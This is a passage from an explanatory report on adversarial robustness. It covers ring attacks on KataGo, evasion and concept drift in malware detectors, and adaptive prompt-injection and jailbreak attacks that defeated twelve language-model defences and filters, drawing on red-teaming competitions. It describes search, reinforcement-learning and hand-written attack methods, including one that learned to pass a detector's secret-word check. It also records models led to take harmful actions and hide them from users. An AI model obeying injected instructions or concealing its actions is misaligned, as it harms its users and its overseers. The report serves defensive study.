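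| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
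| Network after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each round of training protected KataGo against the attack it had practised on, so the defence would have passed a static test using that attack. The protection did not carry over to the next attack, even when the two looked nearly the same to a person. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people can easily defend against all of them, usually by capturing the inner group. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

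Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, since the transformer shared it. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may rarely see positions that neither side would aim for. If so, the rings were out of distribution for the first KataGo network, although they were legal and easy for people to handle. That fits Fortuna's first premise, but it makes the later failures more surprising, because by then the training included rings.

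The third premise, that an opponent can always make new tasks, is strictly false for Go because the game has a finite number of positions. But there are about 10^172 of them, and the attackers did not run out of new tasks in any of these experiments. Zhu and Han's theorem allows such a contest to settle at a fixed point, though nine rounds of alternating training had not reached one that was safe for KataGo. Nine rounds with one method of attack are too few to show that no safe fixed point exists.

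### What the attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. For a 50% win rate, this is at most the compute used to train the target, since an attacker could use the same amount to train an equally strong player and win half the games without exploiting any weakness. Training the successful adversaries against KataGo and the nine-round network took between 5% and 26% of the target's training compute.

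The transformer breaks this pattern because its training took only 563 GPU-days, while its adversary's took 2,632. But 2,223 of those went into training the original ring adversary, and adapting it to the transformer took only about 409 more. The 467% figure therefore reflects the compute already used for the original adversary and is not evidence that transformers are hard to attack. The original adversary's training compute is listed as 14% of KataGo's in Wang and colleagues and 10% in Tseng and colleagues. Both papers give the adversary 2,223 GPU-days, but the second has a higher estimate for KataGo.

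These percentages compare the attack's compute with the compute used to train KataGo to play Go. The defence alone probably used far less compute than the attack. KataGo's training between December 2022 and December 2023 took about 10,400 GPU-days. If games from the special positions made up 0.3% of that training and took as much compute as other games, the defence used about 31 GPU-days. Retraining the ring adversary to beat the resulting network took about 1,100 GPU-days. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side also used more compute, 18 times as much as the defending side.

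Defending against a known attack therefore took fewer resources than discovering a new one. Even so, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. A defender who waits for each attack loses games until the repair is ready. A defender who wants to train on attacks before anyone uses them has to spend the resources to discover them, and can't know how many remain. An attacker can stop after finding one. The researchers therefore see more efficient ways of generating varied attacks as one route to a robust program, since a large enough collection might cover the weaknesses that matter.

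Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary playing strength. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of games against the network that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength in return for robustness. In principle, strength and robustness need not conflict in Go, because neither amateurs nor adversaries could beat a perfect player, but training time spent on strange positions is not available for normal ones.

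### Objections to the experiments

The attackers had an advantage because their adversary could play a very large number of games against a network that never learned from its losses. A human professional who lost to a ring would probably avoid the next one. Wang and colleagues reply that developers commonly train a model and then release it with fixed weights. KataGo's developers did respond between releases, but each new release also had fixed weights. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, though they did not test any. The chance to update during an attack may be the most useful difference between security and the Go experiments, because a defender who notices thousands of odd attempts can change the system before the attacker has finished practising.

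Access to the network also makes an attack easier to find. KataGo's code and weights are public, so anyone can run a private copy indefinitely, while a company that keeps its detector on its own servers can limit queries and watch for suspicious ones. Wang and colleagues tested how much the attack depended on access by playing the adversary against two programs it had never trained on. It beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, which is far less often than it beat KataGo but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, because a person who understands the idea can adapt it to another program. Keeping the network secret would have made the attack harder to find, but it would not have protected a similar program once the idea was public.

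Search offers better protection against some attacks than against others. The new ring attack on the nine-round network won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the gift attack also weakened with more search. But the ninth-round adversary's win rate fell by only 17 percentage points when the network's search increased sixteenfold. Wang and colleagues accept that search improves robustness but deny that it can make a program fully robust alone. Slow search is also a bigger problem in security than on a Go server, since a filter that reads a million emails cannot spend an hour on each.

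Both teams are cautious about extending the result to other fields. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and no experiment on Go can rule that out. Tseng and colleagues argue instead that Go should be an easy place to build a robust system, because the attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves each turn and the defender is far above human level. But a Go program has to make every move itself, while the company in the phishing example could also require a security key at login. The closest thing to such a safeguard in these experiments is the rule the researchers added to block the passing trick, which applied regardless of the network's estimate of the position. The retrained adversary then had to find a different weakness.

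### KataGo in 2026

In ordinary play, KataGo is still far stronger than human players. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones on the board. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat* puts this advantage at about 18 points and notes that KataGo had won numerous unofficial games against professionals on the same terms. Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game was impossible at present, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

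Shin won without a ring, and in the deciding game he avoided complicated fights and built secure territory. He had studied KataGo for months, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes his view that the program "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. This may be because its search evaluates moves against replies as good as its own, so it rates a trap that might catch a human no higher than any other losing move. The match is evidence about how a strong player can hold on to a head start, though Shin was not confident that he could do it consistently.

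In August 2026 KataGo also released a transformer-based network design. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reported significantly better results in ordinary play, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against the new networks, so their resistance to one is unknown.

Earlier results with transformers are mixed. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than KataGo and was still vulnerable to a ring attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates transformer layers with conventional ones, and reports that it defended better against the ring adversary than a purely conventional network did. However, this test used an existing adversary, and KataGo's 2023 and 2024 networks had also done well against the old adversary before researchers trained a new one.

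## Malware detectors that lose accuracy as attackers change

The attacks on KataGo were research projects, whereas malware authors adapt to detectors for a living. Malware detection is one of the longest-running contests between defenses that use machine learning and attackers who respond to them. Researchers have collections of old files labeled by date, so they can measure how much accuracy a detector loses after its training ends.

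### How a detector reads a file

A static malware detector judges a program from its file, without running it. It first converts the file into a list of numbers called features. For a Windows program, these include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, details of its digital signature and whether it contains text that looks like a web address. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset with 2,568 features for each Windows file. For an Android app, most features are yes-or-no, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages. A learning program then finds combinations of features that separate malicious from legitimate files in the training data.

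The simplest detectors give each feature a weight and flag a file if the weights of its features add up to at least some threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 3, and permission to send texts counts +2, a hard-coded internet address +2 and a popular payment library −3. A malicious app with the first two features scores 4, so the detector flags it. The attacker can't remove the permission if the app makes money by sending expensive texts, but can add the payment library without using it. This lowers the score to 1 without changing what the app does.

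Malware authors have many such options, including padding the file, compiling it with other settings, replacing one system call with another that does the same job, and packing the code so that it becomes readable only when it runs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes researchers who reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus engine. They found that it strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files, and they got malicious files past it by adding those sequences to them.

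When a detector blocks a file, the malware's author learns that something in the file gave it away, and can change one thing at a time until it passes. Many authors do this before they attack anyone, so victims receive only versions that have already passed. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware authors often upload early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and revise the code until no product detects it.

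A file that passes VirusTotal may still be caught by the security product on a customer's computer. According to Raff and colleagues, security companies tend to share only older or partial detection logic through VirusTotal because their newest methods are part of their competitive advantage.

### Why random splits overstate accuracy

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code or behaviour. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets puts programs from the same families in both, and some of the training programs may have appeared later than the test files. In use, however, a detector has to classify programs from families that did not exist when its training ended.

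Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

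F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When apps were split at random into training and test sets, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Drebin's average recall over those two years was 0.48, so it missed about half of the malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested detectors on apps older than the training data, Drebin scored 0.76. Older malware is easier to detect because later collections still contain variants of earlier families.

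A test with too much malware can also overstate a detector's performance. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it flags 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector flags 720 correctly and 5 wrongly, and its F1 rises to 0.89. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with random splits and 90% malware, close to its designers' best published result, which came from a similar setting.

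Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose three rules: all training files must be older than all test files, the malicious and legitimate files in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. Under these rules, a third detector, based on deep learning, had the highest score over the two years, at 0.64. It had looked about equal to Drebin when the data was split randomly.

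Splitting training and test data by date can still leak future information through the labels. A file from March may have its correct label only because scanners recognised it in June, and a detector trained in April could not have used that label. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) reports that such labels raised measured detection from 72% to 91%, with 0.5% of legitimate files flagged in both cases.

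### Newer measurements

Malware researchers call the change behind these losses concept drift, and its speed varies a lot. Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They trained a detector, made of many decision trees, on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. At a threshold that flagged 1% of legitimate files, it still caught 94.5% of the malware.

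Two smaller tests were harder. One used 2,709 files from 75 families that appeared only after training had ended. The other, a "challenge set", used 6,315 malicious files that every scanner on VirusTotal had missed at first. Joyce and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient) of 0.997 for the full test, 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the challenge set.

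These figures exaggerate the drop because precision falls when malware is rare, and malware made up half of the files in the full test but only 1% to 2% in the other two. The chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random legitimate one does not depend on how common malware is. It was 99.7% in the full test and 95.4% for the challenge set, so wrong rankings became about 15 times as common.

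Results were much worse on the challenge set than on the new-family test, although its higher share of malware should have made high precision easier. Its files came from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so their age cannot explain the difficulty. Evading existing scanners seems to have mattered more than belonging to a new family. This is partly because the researchers chose files that had evaded 70 products, and such files are likely to evade one more.

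The losses are much larger over longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, in *LAMDA*. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for a first test, and never updated the detectors. The table shows the results for a detector that combines decision trees.

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Legitimate apps flagged |
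|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The last row is less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests because it gives each year equal weight, even though the dataset has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. Accuracy dropped sharply in 2017 and was better in 2019–2022 than in 2018, so the decline was not steady. On an older Android dataset, the same kind of detector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed about level.

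Between these extremes, *AsmRAG* (2026) tracks three Windows detectors from June 2023 to December 2024. A detector using an earlier version of the features in Joyce and colleagues' dataset fell from 0.948 to 0.905. The paper's own system, which uses a language model and looks up known code with a similar function, fell from 0.968 to 0.951. Its designers attribute the smaller loss to comparing code by function, since a new variant can look different while doing the same malicious work.

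A detector's average accuracy can stay high even when it suddenly fails on one malware family. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), detectors retrained at regular intervals stayed at about 98% accuracy on four families, but accuracy on a fifth, wacatac, fell to 60% in the middle of the year.

### Attackers, compilers and ordinary software

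Some of this drift would happen even if malware authors ignored the detectors. New compilers cause some of it, and Raff and colleagues also point to new operating system versions. Legitimate software changes too, so a feature that once marked an app as suspicious may become normal. Haque and colleagues list developers' habits, Android updates and attackers' tactics as causes. They consider attackers' tactics the most important but do not measure the three separately.

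The errors in their data point towards changes in malware. Over time, the detector missed far more malware while flagging fewer legitimate apps, which would be surprising if new legitimate software were the main problem. But a detector that recognises fewer and fewer of the features in new apps would also flag fewer apps of both kinds, whatever the cause.

In *TESSERACT*'s data, ordinary software development changed apps enough to affect a detector's verdicts. Drebin scored 0.77 instead of 0.58 when the legitimate and malicious apps came from different periods. Pendlebury and colleagues explain that a detector can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by system functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

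*Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), which uses Pendlebury and colleagues' dataset, comes closest to isolating attackers' responses. About 100 features caused most of Drebin's decline. Malware had begun to include some that were typical of legitimate apps and to drop others that were typical of malware. The paper interprets both changes as deliberate disguise. This is plausible, since a malware author would make these changes to lower the score in the example above. But malware authors also use popular libraries for convenience and drop outdated functions when Android does, so the changes alone don't prove intent.

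A better test would be to recompile old malware with new tools and measure how much the detector's score changes when the malware's author has done nothing in response. Until someone does this on a large scale, the total loss of accuracy is only an upper limit on the loss caused by attackers adapting. Some attackers may hardly adapt at all. Most of the ten malware families that Haque and colleagues found in every year from 2013 to 2024 kept fairly stable features.

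### A race between two cycles

When a detector misses a variant, the defender has to notice it, label it, retrain the detector and send customers the update. Retraining can be automatic, but noticing and labelling are slow. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites a study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections.

Automatic analysis helps with labelling. *AVMiner* (2022) reports that running a Windows program once in a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching what it does, takes about 180 seconds. But difficult files need many attempts, and some still need expert work, which Raff and colleagues say can take hours or weeks. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand.

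Copying the verdicts of other scanners is quicker but less reliable. *Maat* (2020) describes a legitimate app that no scanner flagged at first but 17 flagged when the researchers resubmitted it. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before collecting final verdicts for their dataset. Waiting improves a benchmark, but a company under attack cannot wait that long. Their method also labels malware as legitimate if every scanner still misses it.

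The effect of these delays depends on how quickly attackers change. Suppose a gang sends out malware at a steady rate and replaces it with a new variant every A days. The detector recognises a share g of new variants at once. For the others, the defender needs D days from a variant's first appearance to a working update. The share of malware missed is then

(1 − g) × D / A,

or simply 1 − g if D is longer than A.

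| New variant every | Update takes | Missed if g = 0 | Missed if g = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 50% | 5% |
| 10 days | 2 days | 20% | 2% |
| 2 days | 2 days | 100% | 10% |
| 2 days | 1 day | 50% | 5% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 100% | 10% |

If a defender cuts its update delay from five days to one, a gang can cancel the benefit by releasing a new variant every two days instead of every ten. Once variants change faster than updates arrive, changing them even faster doesn't help the gang, and only the detector's ability to generalise limits the damage. With a delay of about six months, like the one on ARC-AGI-3, a detector would depend entirely on that ability against any gang that changes its malware monthly.

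This is why attackers gain so much by testing variants before release. If the gang can check each variant against the exact detector its victims use, it sends only those that pass, and g falls to zero however well the detector does on average. The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because old variants usually keep circulating and the detector still catches them.

### Accuracy against robustness

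A "monotonic" detector counters the payment-library trick by counting only signs of malice, so attackers can't lower an app's score with features that are easy to add. In the example, the payment library no longer subtracts 3, and the disguised app scores 4 again. But a real payment app with the same permission and a hard-coded address also scores 4, so the detector now flags it. The company can raise the threshold to avoid such false alarms, but then it misses malware with fewer suspicious features.

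Hoffman describes a trade-off between accuracy, meaning success against malware in general, and robustness, meaning success against malware disguised to deceive the model. Learning systems use any pattern that helps them predict, including patterns that are easy to fake, so removing those patterns takes away useful evidence. In most fields, a developer can accept the risk of a model being deceived if deliberate attacks are unlikely. Malware detectors always face attackers, so their developers have to choose which attackers to stop. For example, training a detector on disguised traffic between malware and its operators can make it worse at recognising undisguised traffic.

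Hoffman also expects the trade-off to hinder defenders more than attackers, who often need a tool to work only once. This is close to Fortuna's fourth premise. But Hoffman points out that many disguises from laboratory studies stop the malware from working or fail against other kinds of detection. A sandbox can catch a program whose file looks harmless. When Hoffman wrote in 2021, Microsoft's antivirus service used three monotonic models alongside other systems, so each model's lower accuracy mattered less. He treats the trade-off as a tendency that researchers were already reducing, and his argument doesn't establish how large it has to be.

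### Retraining with few labels

A defender with few experts can ask them to label only the files the detector is least certain about, which is called active learning. Another option is rejection, in which the detector gives no verdict on doubtful files and holds them for inspection. Pendlebury and colleagues compared both methods for Drebin over two years.

| Method | Apps to label | Apps held for inspection | F1 |
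|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 | 0.72 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Label 5% | 3,589 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Label 25% | 17,989 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 |

At 80 labels a day, labelling the 709 apps would take about nine days spread over two years, and it brought more than half of the possible improvement. Labelling everything would take 900 days, longer than the test itself. This is good evidence for Fortuna's view that AI defenders need human partners, but it also suggests that a little human work can help a lot if the detector chooses the right files.

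MaMaDroid benefited less. Rejection lowered its score from 0.32 to 0.28, and even when every app was labelled each month, it reached only 0.68. Retraining cannot fully make up for features that go out of date quickly. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), concludes that retrained detectors may still perform unevenly over time.

Later researchers have tried to retrain detectors only when necessary. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, sort malware into clusters and treat a change in how well the clusters hold together as a sign of drift. Detectors retrained on this signal generally came within 1% of the accuracy of those retrained on a fixed schedule, with much less computation. The warning signs in the study of wacatac and the other families were less useful. When the study compared malware with legitimate files, their average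 correlation with the next change in accuracy was only about 0.2, so they gave little notice of a failure like wacatac's.

Continual learning updates a detector with new files instead of retraining it from scratch. The detector may then stop recognizing old malware, which attackers can still use. Haque and colleagues report that this happened to malware detectors in earlier experiments, and that mixing stored old examples into the new training data reduced the problem. They still describe the approach as fairly underexplored.

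Few-shot methods, which learn from a handful of examples, would help most in the first hours of an attack, before experts have labelled many files. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) mentions one that adapts a Windows detector to changed malware. Raff and colleagues consider such methods necessary for any system in use, but say that candidates such as putting new examples in a language model's prompt still need much more testing.

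Attackers can also target the systems that detect drift. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked drift detectors together with the malware classifiers they support, using disguised files and tampered training data. Attacks designed for the classifiers affected the drift detectors differently, so a defender cannot infer the robustness of one from tests of the other.

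## Twelve language-model defences tested again by adaptive attackers

Malware detectors did better on old files than on new ones. Language-model defences may likewise do better on old attacks than on new ones, and their designers have mostly tested them on published attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences with methods adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

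Nasr and colleagues presented the work at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in 2026. Nine of the 14 authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and one of the products the team broke is made by Google.

The defences address two threats, prompt injection and jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, to make it act against its user. For example, an AI assistant summarising an employee's email might read a message containing instructions to forward the company's invoices to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer forbids, such as help with making a weapon. A company can limit the damage from an injection by restricting what the assistant may do with email, but such restrictions don't help against a jailbreak, because the attacker needs only the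 model's answer.

### How the attackers searched

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input affects the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see either the finished text alone or also the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs. Someone attacking a commercial assistant usually sees only the text.

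All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising and uses them to update the next round of proposals. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways:

- A gradient method used the model's weights to choose changes to the text.
- A reinforcement-learning method trained one language model to attack another, rewarding it for higher scores.
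- A search method kept a pool of earlier attempts and had a language model rewrite the better ones.
- People wrote attacks by hand and revised them after seeing what happened.

The search method is little better than guessing unless its scores distinguish attempts that nearly worked from those that came nowhere close. A second language model therefore read the defended system's response to each attempt and rated the attempt from 1 to 10. These ratings helped the attacker in the same way as the phishing filter's suspicion score.

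### Four assumptions about attacks

The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for seven defences on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar while reading text that an attacker partly controls. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The search attack could query the defended system up to 800 times per test. All columns except the last are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median covers only the tests in which the search succeeded.

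| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed | Search attack succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
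| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change only the prompt. Their designers assumed that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's request. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Neither helps much when the injected text presents the attacker's task as a step towards the user's own, because focusing more on the user's request then gives the model more reason to take that step.

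The paper's most striking contrast for these two defences is between attack success rates of about 1% and over 95%. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, so it doesn't show the effect of Spotlighting alone. The search attack raised the rate to 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses an automatically optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack beat it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

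Three other defences train the model on known attacks, in the hope that it will learn to resist new ones. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which also defends against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in every case tested.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, which rely on malicious text looking different from harmless text. The search attack had access to each filter's confidence score, and it succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them. Against PIGuard it succeeded only 71% of the time, but Gemini completed just 39% of users' tasks with that filter, compared with 74% without it.

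Some of the filters' failures may come from missing context rather than from unfamiliar input, as in Fortuna's account of brittleness. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, and a filter given only the message cannot check whether the company really has the policy mentioned in it. Even with training on more attacks, a filter would still either let such messages through or block genuine ones.

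The remaining two defences each depend on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attack learned to pass this check while redirecting the main model to another task, which the model then did with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one on the second run. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the incoming text probably caused it. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, so secrecy gave only limited protection.

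Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the assistant settles its plan before reading untrusted text. The attacks would be certain to fail against these designs in most of the chosen tests. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks.

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how a static test can mislead. AgentDojo's template never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would have received a perfect score. But the search attack succeeded in 75% of tests on the undefended model.

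A published set of attacks records what worked on earlier systems. Defence designers can train on it and adjust their methods until its attacks fail. After that, a low attack success rate mainly measures how well the defence has memorised those attacks or learned features they share. Malware researchers had much the same problem when they split their data into training and test sets at random.

Training on known attacks failed for a similar reason. A model can make fewer errors on the training examples by learning to ignore the forms that injected commands take there, without learning to distinguish the user's instructions from everyone else's. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in most attempts against the trained defences by imitating instructions from the system itself. KataGo's training on rings had the same limitation.

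Nasr and colleagues point to a better method from work on image classifiers. Adversarial training made these classifiers meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. GPT-Red applies this idea to language models by training an attacker and a defender together.

The attackers did not need new ideas to defeat the defences. The researchers looked through the search method's successful attacks and noticed no completely new strategy. The method had combined and reworded known tricks until one worked. Fortuna's third premise is that an opponent can always make new tasks, and here the tasks had to be new only in a weak sense to cause trouble. But a defence that recognised the underlying tricks could in principle stop many attacks it had never seen.

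### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each of the 40 challenges had an AgentDojo task. Participants could watch the assistant's actions before revising their text, and they beat every challenge.

People and the search method both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as beaten if any one of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

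A 100% success rate in this sense is possible even when very few attempts succeed. On one task, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. These rates partly reflect how participants spent their time, since they chose what to submit and could improve with practice. On another task, the rate was 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard, though the filter probably didn't make the model weaker.

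The competition gives some support to Fortuna's case for human partners, but in a different role. Fortuna proposes that people judge each message as it arrives, whereas in the competition they were useful for finding weaknesses before an attacker did. Nasr and colleagues recommend that laboratories keep using human testers and give them full details of the defence.

### Two independent checks

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar result with other methods in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on 100 cases. The attackers had white-box access and used gradients to add text that would make the assistant carry out their instruction. Every defence failed more than half the time.

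One of the eight was a detector from Protect AI, the company whose filter Nasr and colleagues also tested. It caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted injections used against one assistant and 10% of those used against the other. The assistants ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, which are small and old by current standards, and few attackers have white-box access to a commercial model. The study is therefore better evidence about how to test defences than about how often today's assistants would fail.

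In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used more recent models and gave the attacker much less to work with. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios, such as one in which an assistant reviews a vendor's questionnaire. A language model plays the attacker and sees only the scenario, the defender's replies and whether each attempt worked. The attacker has 15 rounds, and the defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

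| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

After only one round, an evaluation would have found all three models almost perfect. (Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds in the conference abstract, but later revised it.) The success rate was still rising in round 15, so the figure for that round reflects the researchers' computing budget rather than the most the attacker could achieve.

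In a small experiment by Jain and colleagues, almost all the benefit of extra rounds came from the attacker learning from earlier attempts. Fifteen attempts should succeed more often than one even without learning, so they tested the effect of repetition alone on three scenarios by hiding the earlier attempts and replies from the attacker. Without this history, the attacker won none of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same number of attempts and access to the history won 13.

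Memory also helped the defender. In another test on three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests against a defender that forgot everything between rounds, compared with 31% against one that remembered the conversation. A real attacker can often get round this by opening a new session for each attempt, so the company would need to recognise attempts from different sessions as parts of one attack.

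A simple change to the prompt also reduced this adaptive attacker's success, so prompting may be a better defence than Nasr and colleagues' results suggest. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main document over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios, where the attack relied on false claims of authority, but did not change in a scenario about leaking a password. The added paragraph helped where its assumption about the attack was correct, though the attacker had only 15 rounds and might have found a way past it with more.

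Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests. The models had no real tools, so a successful attack meant that the defender produced a forbidden output, such as a secret or an approval, not that any damage followed.

### How current models compare

The largest public comparison comes from a three-week, $40,000 competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the assistant take a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply.

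Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack, and Dziemian and colleagues think that its developer's training methods matter more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, concludes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help companies choose between models.

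Several of the developers sponsored the competition and employ some of the authors, though participants did not know which model they were attacking. The rates also combine attempts by skilled attackers and beginners. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers can rarely do, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

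For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. This fits the premise that opponents can always make new tasks, but the count excludes only exact duplicates, so many of the successes may be the same trick reworded. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical texts. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is close to the situation in Fortuna's fourth premise, where an attacker has one idea and needs only to multiply it.

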